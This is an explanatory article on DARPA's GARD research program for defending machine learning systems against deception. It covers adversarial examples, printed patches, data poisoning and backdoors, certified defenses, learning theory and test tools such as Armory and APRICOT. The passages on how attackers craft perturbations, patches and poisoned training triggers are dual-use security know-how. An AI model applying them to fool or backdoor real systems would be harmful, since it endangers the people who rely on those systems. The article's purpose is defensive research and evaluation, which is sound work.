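# DARPA's GARD program: Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, 2019–2024

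## What GARD set out to do

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US Department of Defense agency that pays outside teams to develop early-stage technology. From 2019 to 2024, GARD funded universities and companies to protect machine learning systems, which learn from example data, against people who try to fool them. The teams worked on mathematical theory, defenses and a shared method for testing defenses, and they released tools and data to the public.

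### How an attacker fools a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced the program, gives the example of a stop sign with visual alterations that would not trouble a human driver. A self-driving car's machine learning model mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and a car acting on that error would accelerate through the stop.

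The alteration can be too faint to notice. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD for much of its life, recalled another famous case in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, in which researchers added a little noise to a picture of a panda and the system labeled it a gibbon. An attacker who has the model can create such noise by calculating which way to change each pixel slightly to move the output toward a wrong answer. The attacker can therefore produce at will an input that would almost never arise by chance.

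Other attacks work in the physical world. An adversarial patch is a printed or digitally inserted pattern that covers part of a scene and makes a model err. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker, designed with knowledge of the algorithm, that makes the algorithm overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. A defense that protects only the digital file cannot stop a printed patch, because the patch is already in the scene when the camera records it.

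An attacker can also interfere earlier, during training. A model applies relationships it finds in its training data to new cases, so anyone who can corrupt that data can change what the model learns. This attack, called data poisoning, can leave a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker later triggers with a chosen signal.

How hard a system is to defend depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its internal numerical settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A transfer attack, which DARPA also called "blind", requires no access to the target because the attacker builds it on one model and uses it against another. DARPA thought researchers had neglected transfer attacks, which defeat any defense that relies only on keeping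 the model secret.

### The state of the field in 2019

DARPA published the call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), on February 12, 2019. In it, DARPA wrote that the field appeared "increasingly pessimistic". Researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, but most defenses were designed for particular attacks, and new attacks soon defeated them. Attackers also needed less and less knowledge of their targets, and some theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, were inevitable.

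The most promising defense was adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. For each training input x with correct answer y, the procedure searches for the change δ that does most damage, within a size limit ε. It then adjusts the model's settings θ to reduce the error on the changed input. With L standing for the error, the aim is to minimize over θ the average value of

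max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This method is appealing because it is meant to resist every attack that stays within the limit, however the attacker found it. DARPA saw two drawbacks. Training was slow, and the protection held only for the measure of change chosen in advance, written here as ‖δ‖. For example, if the limit is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount, the training offers no assurance against a sticker, which changes only a few pixels but changes them completely.

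DARPA also criticized how researchers tested defenses. Much of the work used image datasets too simple to show how defenses would perform in large systems, and researchers often assumed that attackers had unlimited computing power. Without a theory of why models were vulnerable, defenders could not tell which weaknesses they had missed. GARD would therefore fund defenses against broad classes of attack, and its call for proposals explicitly excluded research aimed only at specific attacks.

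Hava Siegelmann, the program manager at the time, used the immune system as a model for this kind of general defense because it remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. Under the call, biology could inspire a defense, but resemblance to a living system did not count as evidence that the defense worked.

### How DARPA organized the work

DARPA gave the program three objectives, each with its own technical area: a theoretical foundation for defensible AI, general defense algorithms built on sound principles, and an evaluation framework to show which defense works best in a given situation.

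Teams in TA1.1 worked on theory. They were to look for the causes of vulnerability, devise measures of robustness, or work out the trade-offs of a defense under a given threat, and to publish the results. TA1.2, which DARPA called the heart of the program, covered the defenses. TA2 was the testbed, software for testing all the defenses against the same attacks. DARPA expected to choose several teams for TA1 and one for TA2. The TA2 team would also supply the reference attacks and the simple defenses used for comparison.

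An organization could bid for both TA1 and TA2 but could not win both, so no organization would build the test for its own defense. A separate government evaluator, whom DARPA did not recruit through the call, would devise the test scenarios and run the evaluations.

The plan covered 48 months in three phases, each harder than the one before:

- Phase 1 (12 months) used a single sensor, such as one camera or one microphone.
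- Phase 2 (18 months) added multiple sensors of the same kind, combinations of attacks, backdoors and black-box attacks.
- Phase 3 (18 months) brought in mixed inputs such as sound with video, defenses that adapt or gather more data for themselves, and white-box attacks.

Every TA1.2 team had to defend still images, in datasets at least as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Each team also had to defend audio, video or both. The audio tests began with classifying sounds and telling apart 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent. The video tests began with identifying and locating objects. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. That requirement was ambitious, especially for audio, where DARPA knew of no published physical attack or defense.

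GARD did not cover data theft or privacy, ordinary cybersecurity, robustness to natural noise, or methods that only detect an attack. Military systems and datasets were also out of scope because the program was basic research, so evidence that its techniques worked on the Defense Department's own systems would have to come from elsewhere. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of its request to Congress, still described the techniques as essential if the department was to rely on machine learning "in contested environments".

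Teams could not invent new attacks to advance their research. GARD relied on published attacks, which the TA2 team would add as they appeared and adapt to each scenario. This kept the money on defense, but it also limited how much the test results can prove. The most demanding test of a defense is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defense, and a brand-new defense has no published attack of that kind.

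### How DARPA measured success

DARPA scored defenses with four accuracy figures. N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense. P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. B is its accuracy under the same attack with a baseline defense, a known method that serves as the standard of comparison; DARPA's example was adversarial training in the form developed by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. Two ratios follow:

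- Defense Figure of Merit: DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)
- Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense: DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the defense recovers, so 1 means full recovery. DIBD compares the new defense's gain with that of a known baseline defense, so a value above 1 means the new defense does better.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an attack cuts that to 10%. The baseline defense raises it to 30%, and a new defense raises it to 50%. The new defense has recovered 40 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline recovered 20, so the new defense's DIBD is 40/20, or 2.

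The targets rose steeply from phase to phase:

| Input | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The example defense would pass the first phase for images. To reach a DFOM of 0.95 in the third phase, it would need more than 86% accuracy under attack, almost as high as without an attack. Attackers in that phase would also have full knowledge of the model.

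The difficulty of the DIBD targets depends heavily on how good the baseline is. If a defense can at best restore the original accuracy, DIBD can never exceed (N − P) / (B − P). A score of 3 is therefore possible only if the baseline recovers no more than a third of the lost accuracy. Had the baseline in the example reached 50%, a DIBD of 3 would have required an accuracy of 130%. A score of 100 requires a baseline that recovers 1% of the loss or less. DARPA's final targets for sound and video therefore made sense only if existing methods were close to useless. The call describes goals in terms of "DFOM or DIBD", so it is unclear whether a team had to meet both targets.

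Scores also vary with the inputs chosen for the test. DARPA asked for the whole spread of results and set the targets at the 90th percentile of scores over random samples. Read literally, that requires only the best tenth of samples to reach the target, though the drafters may have meant that all but the worst tenth should reach it.

Neither ratio includes the defended model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. This omission matters because, as Draper told the Open Source Initiative, a more robust system tends to be slightly less accurate. Both ratios also overstate a defense's strength if the attack is poorly suited to it, since the weak attack keeps M high. DARPA also intended evaluators to weigh computing time, energy use, detection errors and how much the attacker needed to know. A defense could meet its target and still require too much computing time or energy to be practical.

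### People, partners and money

The call listed Siegelmann as the technical contact, but she did not run the program for long. Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, said that he took over shortly before work began, when another manager had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. *GARD* (2022), from the Pentagon's test and evaluation office (DOT&E), still listed him as project lead. In April 2024, ClearanceJobs quoted Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA program manager, on GARD's aims.

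Draper counted about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work and developed most of the algorithms. IBM, MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government) and the contractor Two Six Technologies did most of the testing and evaluation. Google and the University of Chicago also took part. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology formed one of the defense teams, with Intel as prime contractor. Intel (2020) announced the project that April as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The project's first task was to improve object detection by checking whether the objects a model detects are consistent in space, time and meaning, both within an image and from one video frame to the next.

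Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) reported on GARD in January 2019, and the call for proposals gave bidders an assumed start date of December 1 that year. Several accounts give the wrong starting date. Hunter (2022), on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, called GARD a new program in January 2022, ClearanceJobs wrote that it was announced that month, and NDTV had the research running "since 2022". The confusion probably goes back to a press release of December 21, 2021, DARPA (2021), which publicized the program's open resources: the Armory testbed, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and APRICOT, a set of photographs of adversarial patches.

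The budget papers also show GARD beginning in 2019. DARPA listed $6.1 million for it in fiscal 2019, as an outgrowth of its earlier Lifelong Learning Machines program, and requested $17.2 million for fiscal 2020, when work on defenses and the testbed was due to increase. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

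## What the theory proved: guarantees and their limits

Part of GARD's theory work concerned certified defenses, which rest on a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The proof for a single input is called a certificate. Unlike the defenses that new attacks kept defeating, a certificate covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented.

A certified defense has two accuracy figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs the model gets right when nobody attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right and for which it also has a certificate of the required size. Accuracy under a permitted attack is therefore at least as high as certified accuracy.

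Several of the results come from the University of Maryland, where Tom Goldstein led a GARD project on attacks during and after training. The university's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award* lists the team, and UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* includes certifiable guarantees among the project's goals.

### How randomized smoothing works

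Randomized smoothing can add certificates to almost any classifier, whatever its internal design. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact guarantee for it in 2019, before GARD's research began. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel value. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.
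2. Run the classifier on each noisy copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Calculate from the count how far an attacker would have to move the input before another label could win.

The last step works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most votes stay the same. If the winning label has a large enough lead, too few votes can change to overturn it.

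Let q₁ be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label and q₂ the share that receive the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 99% of the copies receive the winning label and 1% the runner-up, then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

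Nobody can calculate the true shares for a deep network, so researchers estimate them, usually from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and accept a 0.1% chance of error. They also have to choose σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the images harder to recognize. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 color photographs in ten classes. A classifier was right 93% of the time without noise, 81% when smoothed with σ at 0.25, and 49% with σ at 1.

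### Why the guarantee shrinks for large images

A straight-line distance is only one way to measure a change. It belongs to a family of measures that a number p distinguishes:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where d is the number of values in the input. Setting p to 2 gives the straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more and more, and when p is infinite the measure is simply the largest change to any one value. That last measure suits an attacker who alters every pixel a little, too faintly for anyone to notice.

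Smoothing protects poorly against this attacker. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for p above 2 the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

The paper's acknowledgments cite HR001119S0026, the number of DARPA's GARD call.

The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the pixel values. Random noise raises some values and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out, and the sum varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds a small amount ε to every value moves the sum by εd, because all the changes point the same way. An ε of roughly σ/√d is enough to change the classifier's answer. A certificate calculated only from vote shares has to hold for every classifier with those shares, including this one, so it cannot guarantee robustness against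 a larger ε.

With p infinite, the formula becomes 1/√d. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values and a 224×224 one has 150,528, which is 49 times as many, so the bound on the change to each value shrinks by a factor of √49, or 7. At the earlier example's radius of 0.58, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value of the small image by about 0.0105, or 2.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For the large image, the same radius allows a change of 0.4 of a step, which is less than the smallest change the file can store.

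Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best noise in a broad family of distributions. Noise spread evenly between two limits has a worse bound. When p is infinite, that bound is proportional to 1/d, which would mean a 49-fold drop.

A larger σ could make up for the larger d if classifiers tolerate more noise on large images, which contain redundant detail. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they shrank CIFAR-10 photographs to 16×16 and 8×8 pixels and got larger certified radii at the higher resolutions. But people usually use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at the same σ, the certified radius for large p fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. The theorem covers only noise drawn independently for each value and certificates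 that use only the top two vote shares, so it doesn't rule out better results from other kinds of noise or from certificates that use more information.

Zeng and colleagues, who name GARD in their acknowledgments, moved the noise inside the network. They split the network into an encoder, which turns the image into an internal description, and a classifier, which labels that description. Only the classifier then has to process the thousands of noisy copies. To make the certificate apply to the original image, they built the encoder from orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. A change of 0.4 to the image then changes the description by at most 0.4, so the same certified radius holds for the image.

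The method made certification faster. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 8 seconds instead of 12, and an ImageNet image about 47 seconds instead of 91. But at σ = 0.25 the average radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.654 to 0.532 on ImageNet. The method was still subject to the dimension limit. An encoder that preserves every distance cannot compress images into fewer dimensions, and in the CIFAR-10 tests the internal description had more than ten times as many values as the image.

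Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reduced the dimension in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Their method splits each image into two half-size images, each made from one diagonal of every 2×2 block of pixels. Neighboring pixels are so alike that each half still shows the whole scene. The method smooths the halves separately and adds up their votes. If both halves are as confident as the full image would have been, the straight-line radius grows by a factor of √2, an increase of about 41%.

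The share of CIFAR-10 images certified at a radius of 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% with standard training, and from 57.8% to 67.9% when a second model removed noise first. On ImageNet, the share rose from 48.4% to 52.0% with standard training and from 46.2% to 53.4% with noise removal. These gains are useful, but a factor of √2 recovers little of a sevenfold loss. The paper's results for ordinary smoothing also support the 2020 theorem. At σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on ImageNet. The ImageNet radius was about a third larger, but it would have to be seven times larger to keep the per-pixel guarantee steady.

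### Certificates against patches

None of these certificates is much use against a sticker. Levine and Feizi (2020) designed a certificate for that case in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, whose acknowledgments also cite the GARD call. Their method blanks out all but one vertical band of the image instead of adding noise, and the classifier labels the whole image from that band. It repeats this for every position of the band, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

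A patch can only affect the bands it touches. If the patch is m pixels wide and each band is s pixels wide, the patch touches m + s − 1 bands. In the worst case, the leading label loses one vote and the runner-up gains one for each of those bands, so the patch can't change the result if the leading label is ahead by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed order.

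On CIFAR-10 the image is 32 pixels wide and the best band width was 4, with bands wrapping around the edge to give 32 positions. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so the attacker can cut the lead by 16. Two possible votes on a photograph of a dog show the difference:

| Votes before the attack | Lead | Worst case after the attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 25, cat 7 | 18 | dog 17, cat 15 | yes |
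| dog 22, cat 10 | 12 | dog 14, cat 18 | no |

Because there are only 32 bands, the method can check them all, so its certificate has no sampling error. It runs the classifier 32 times, whereas a comparable randomized method needs 10,000 or more runs.

Against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, up from 30.3% and 47.8% for the previous certified defense. On ImageNet, the scale GARD required of its defense teams, certified accuracy against 42×42 patches was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. The certified accuracy was low, but a new attack had just reduced the best uncertified defense's accuracy to 14%, and no future attack with a 42×42 patch can lower the certified figure.

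The guarantee depends on the attacker using one square patch of a known maximum size. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defense against multiple patches, argues that such assumptions often fail in practice, for example in medical images with irregular flaws in several places. Two separate 5-pixel patches could touch 16 of the 32 bands, so the leading class would need a lead of 32, which means every vote, for the guarantee to hold. Blanking out most of the image can also weaken the model against other attacks. When Levine and Feizi attacked with faint changes to all pixels, their model did somewhat worse than one with no defense.

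### What a model can learn to resist

A certificate applies to a finished model and a particular input. GARD also funded work on the earlier question of whether a learning algorithm can find a robust model at all, and how many examples it needs. HigherGov's *HR00112020003* records a GARD agreement with the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago that grew from $174,000 to about $3.1 million and ran until February 2024.

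The theory starts from a class of classifiers and, for each input, a set of changes an attacker may make. A classifier makes a robust error on an input if any permitted change leads it to a wrong answer. The VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

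Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro extended part of this to robust learning in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), which predates their GARD funding. They proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. However, the learner sometimes has to produce a classifier outside the class, for instance by combining the votes of several classifiers in it. Picking the single classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data, which is an idealized form of adversarial training, can fail. Their bound on the number of training examples needed could also grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

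With GARD funding, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro then showed in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) how to build a robust learner out of an ordinary one. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), they identified exactly which classes are robustly learnable by defining a new dimension that is finite for those classes and infinite for all others. They also constructed a learner that, given about twice as many examples as the best possible learner, has at most four times its error.

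The same paper exposes a weakness in adversarial training. Its example has many pairs of points, one positive and one negative, with a third point between them. In each pair, the attacker can move only one of the two points to the middle, chosen by a coin toss. The right label for the middle point is the label of the point that can reach it. Adversarial training examines possible attacks only around the training examples, so it can only guess on pairs it has not seen, and any method with this limit provably has a robust error of at least one in six. A learner that knows the attacker's options everywhere needs no training examples. Randomized smoothing has some of this advantage because it examines the area around each new input when it makes a prediction.

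How many examples robust learning requires remained an open question until after GARD ended. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that it needs no more than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. If the class contains a classifier with no robust errors, a learner can reduce its robust error to e, with probability 1 − c, using a number of examples proportional to (v + log(1/c))/e, where v is the VC dimension. The method trains a model on each of many random halves of the data and combines their predictions by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reached the same result slightly earlier by a different proof.

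So a shortage of data is not what makes robustness hard in the worst case. Two other obstacles remain. The theorem compares the learner with the best classifier in the class, which may itself be fragile. It also puts no limit on computing time, and the exact version of the method trains a model on every subset of the data, which means more than 10¹⁵ subsets for just 50 examples.

Some GARD theory was further removed from attackers. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), which acknowledges a GARD award, derives guarantees for models that describe each input with a few learned features. A Carnegie Mellon University award entitled "Provably Robust Deep Learning" supported *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, including Kolter, 2021), which studies the examples on which a model does worst. A single model with 90% accuracy gets all of its worst 10% wrong.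 If five such models are arranged so that at least four are right on every example, and one is chosen at random for each prediction, average accuracy is still 90%, but the error on the worst tenth falls from 100% to 20%. The paper notes that people can resubmit a request until the random choice gives the result they want, which matters for security.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

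Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may amount to "security theater". They argue mainly that a certificate shows only how far an input is from a change of label, not whether the label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label would have a certificate for every input. An adversarial example can have one too, so a user cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

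This is correct, but a certificate can also show that tampering did not change the model's answer. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that reaches the model has a certified radius of 0.58. The original image must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. If that label is wrong, either the model would also have mislabeled the original or the attacker exceeded the assumed limit. Tests on labeled data can measure how often the model mislabels original images, and certified accuracy already excludes those images from its count of successes.

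The assumed limit is the weaker point because, as Cullen and colleagues note, an attacker can leave the certified region without making a conspicuous change, either by rotating an image or by measuring changes differently from the defender. They also warn that published radii help attackers by showing them where not to search, which is a good reason to keep the radii private. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" can lead users to neglect other safeguards. Levine and Feizi had given a similar warning about overconfidence in 2020.

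That danger comes from how people describe and use certificates, and the proofs remain valid. But a certificate is useful only to the extent that its threat model matches the real attacker. For a sticker on a stop sign, the relevant certificate is the one for patches, which covered about one image in seven on ImageNet.

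## How defenses were tested, and what the tests showed

A defense without a certificate can be judged only by how well it withstands attacks. GARD ran these attacks with two open-source tools, one for developers and one for testers.

### The toolbox and the testbed

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defenses. A developer can use it to attack a model and see whether a defense helps. It covers altered inputs and data poisoning. It also covers two kinds of attack outside GARD's scope, those that copy a model and those that reveal its training data. According to DARPA, ART began outside the program as a way for academics to share their work. GARD then added datasets and evaluation methods in the hope of making ART a standard.

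Armory is the testbed that DARPA asked for in 2019. It takes many of its attacks from ART and runs them in fixed scenarios, each with its own task, data and threat model. In one scenario, described in Armory's *Scenarios*, a model sorts satellite photographs into 45 kinds of scene with little or no attention from a human operator. The attacker has to prepare a single alteration that works on every photograph, which imitates the constraints of an attack in the physical world.

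A run goes as follows:

1. The tester chooses a configuration file, which specifies the scenario, model, data, attack and any defense.
2. One command, "armory run" followed by the file's location, starts a container, a sealed software environment that is the same on every computer.
3. Inside the container, the scenario's code reads the file and loads the model and data.
4. The code scores the model on the original inputs, applies the attack and scores the model again.
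5. Armory saves the scores, and samples of the altered inputs if the tester wants them, and then deletes the container.

Testers get three of the four figures needed for DARPA's metrics by running the scenario with no defense and then with the baseline defense. They get the fourth by running it with the new defense. Attacks and defenses all follow ART's format, according to Armory's documentation, so testers can swap them freely.

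Poisoning tests need an extra stage because Armory has to train a model on the corrupted data before scoring anything. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a small trigger image to some training pictures of one class and relabels them as another. Armory then measures the trained model's accuracy on clean data and how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen label. A successful attack scores high on both, since the model's owner has no reason to suspect a model that works normally on clean data.

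Some defenses against poisoning filter out suspicious training examples. Armory's *Poisoning* describes a test that GARD researchers devised to check whether a filter discards unusual examples more often than typical ones. Armory's developers called the configuration format for poisoning experiments "complex and disorganized". The setting for the amount of poison specifies a share of one class in some attacks and of the whole dataset in others, so two runs with the same setting may not be comparable.

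### What the baseline defenses scored

Armory's usual baseline defense against altered inputs is compression. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. The table shows results that Armory's developers recorded in 2020 and 2021. The score is accuracy, except in the last row, which uses mean average precision (mAP), the usual 0-to-1 score for object detectors. The final column applies DARPA's formula for DFOM, the share of the lost accuracy that a defense recovers.

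| Scenario | Attack | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, baseline defense | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes | One faint change for all images | 93% | 6% | 40% | 0.39 |
| Satellite scenes | One patch for all images | 93% | 23% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Radar and optical images | Patch on one sensor's image | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Actions in video | Frame saliency, weakest setting | 92% | 0% | 81% | 0.88 |
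| Actions in video | Frame saliency, strongest setting | 92% | 0% | 23% | 0.25 |
| Actions in video | Patch on 10% of the picture | 92% | 2% | 1% | −0.01 |
| Objects in satellite images | Patch of 100×100 pixels | 0.284 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the attack lowered the model's accuracy by 93 − 6 = 87 points, and compression restored 40 − 6 = 34 of them. DFOM is therefore 34/87, or 0.39, which is above the first-phase target of 0.3. Against a patch, compression lowered accuracy further, from 23% to 21%, so DFOM is −2/70, or −0.03.

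The video results show how much a defense's score depends on the attack. Frame saliency is an attack that makes faint changes to a video's frames. Against its weakest setting, compression scored 0.88, above the second-phase target of 0.7. Against its strongest setting, the same defense on the same model scored 0.25 and would have failed the first phase. Compression recovered nothing against a patch. In a speech recognition test, an attack raised the share of wrong words from 10% to 46%, and MP3 compression raised it further, to 53%.

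In the radar-and-optical scenario, the model combines images from two kinds of sensor, and the attacker can alter images from only one of them. A patch covering 5% of either sensor's image reduced accuracy to zero, with or without compression, even though the other sensor's image was unaltered.

DARPA's other metric, DIBD, also fails for that result. It divides a new defense's gain by the baseline's gain, which is zero here, so DIBD is undefined however good the new defense is. The problem is worse for the satellite patch, where the baseline's gain is −2 points. A new defense that gained 40 points would have a DIBD of −20, and a better one would score even lower.

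Compression works against the faint change to satellite scenes, but even there a perfect defense would have a DIBD of only 87/34, or 2.6, below the third-phase target of 3. Adversarial training, DARPA's example of a baseline, would give different numbers, but the metric fails whenever the baseline gains nothing.

### Why the attack has to fit the defense

Another weakness of the DFOM of 0.39 is that Armory's developers built the attack on the undefended model and then tested the defended one on the same altered photographs. The attack therefore did not account for compression. An attacker who knew about the compression would look for changes that survive it.

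*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. The detector had an mAP of 0.490 on the original photographs and 0.144 when each contained a 100×100 patch. JPEG compression raised the score to 0.372, a DFOM of 0.66. When the researchers redesigned the patch to take compression into account, the score dropped to 0.180 and the DFOM to 0.10. Most of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about the compression. The satellite score of 0.39 would probably shrink in the same way.

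Defenses need to be tested with adaptive attacks, but surviving a poor one is little evidence that a defense works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences and broke all of them. The inventors of nearly all thirteen had already run their own adaptive attacks, but often they had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without working out how to change it for theirs.

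Another common fault was that the attack maximized the wrong measure. An attack searches for an input that raises some measure of the model's error. If that measure can rise without changing the model's answer, the attack can fail even against a weak defense. A defense can also hide which direction to search. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump around. This hinders an attack that follows the slope of the error, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

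Adding adversarial training did not fix these defenses. In many cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, because their developers had trained the model on attacks that were too weak.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' inventors had tried, but no single method worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to study each defense and tailor the attack to it. A testbed such as Armory can therefore repeat a known attack exactly but cannot design the right one for a new defense. Armory's developers allowed for this by calling for adaptive attacks in most of the scenarios and including tutorials on writing them with the code, but the strength of a test still depends on the skill and effort of the person who runs it.

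### Photographs of printed patches

MITRE researchers built APRICOT to test whether patch attacks that work in a digital file still work on paper. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each meant to make an object detector report something that isn't there, such as a cat, a suitcase or a person. The patches cover ten target classes and three detectors, with one round and one square patch for every combination. Twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles.

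The researchers optimized the patches over many random positions, sizes and rotations to prepare them for these conditions, but photographed patches were still much less effective than digital ones. Against the detectors they were designed for, digital patches produced the intended false object 23% to 50% of the time, depending on the detector, and photographed patches did so 3% to 17% of the time.

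Printing is only part of the reason, because the photographed patches were also smaller. They typically covered about 2% of the picture, while the digital patches covered 5% to 25%. Among patches covering less than a tenth of the picture, the success rates were 3% to 7% for digital patches and 1% to 15% for photographed ones, so there was no consistent drop. Photographed patches were clearly weaker at the easier task of producing any false object, with small ones succeeding 14% to 41% of the time, compared with 53% to 80% for small digital ones.

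Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to spot the patches, using ordinary photographs with patches pasted in. It found the printed patches with an average precision of 0.943 out of 1, but a control version trained on patches of random noise scored 0.936. The detector had apparently learned to look for bright, busy rectangles and circles, and most of its confident mistakes were on colorful, highly textured objects. When the researchers trained it on patches alone, without ordinary objects, the real patches helped more than noise did (0.739 against 0.478).

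Other methods needed no examples of attacks. One randomly switched off parts of the object detector and checked whether its answer changed, since answers about false objects tended to be less stable. Another looked for areas of an image that a model trained on normal pictures could not reproduce well, though it also flagged foliage. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker with full knowledge of a patch detector could probably evade it.

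Testers cannot use APRICOT to check that warning, because they cannot redesign a patch that is already in a photograph. Its successor, Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT), uses green screens instead. It provides photographs of blank green shapes in 15 scenes, along with records of the lighting, so that testers can digitally insert a new patch and make it look printed. DARPA's 2021 press release said that APRICOT let users project things in 3D, which fits DAPRICOT better.

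The two datasets gave very different results in Armory. The mAP for the attacker's intended objects was 0.057 on APRICOT and 0.91 on DAPRICOT. The strongest attack on DAPRICOT had a target success rate of 99%, which is how often the patch produced the intended object. That rate isn't directly comparable to mAP, which also depends on how precisely the detector locates the object and how confident it is.

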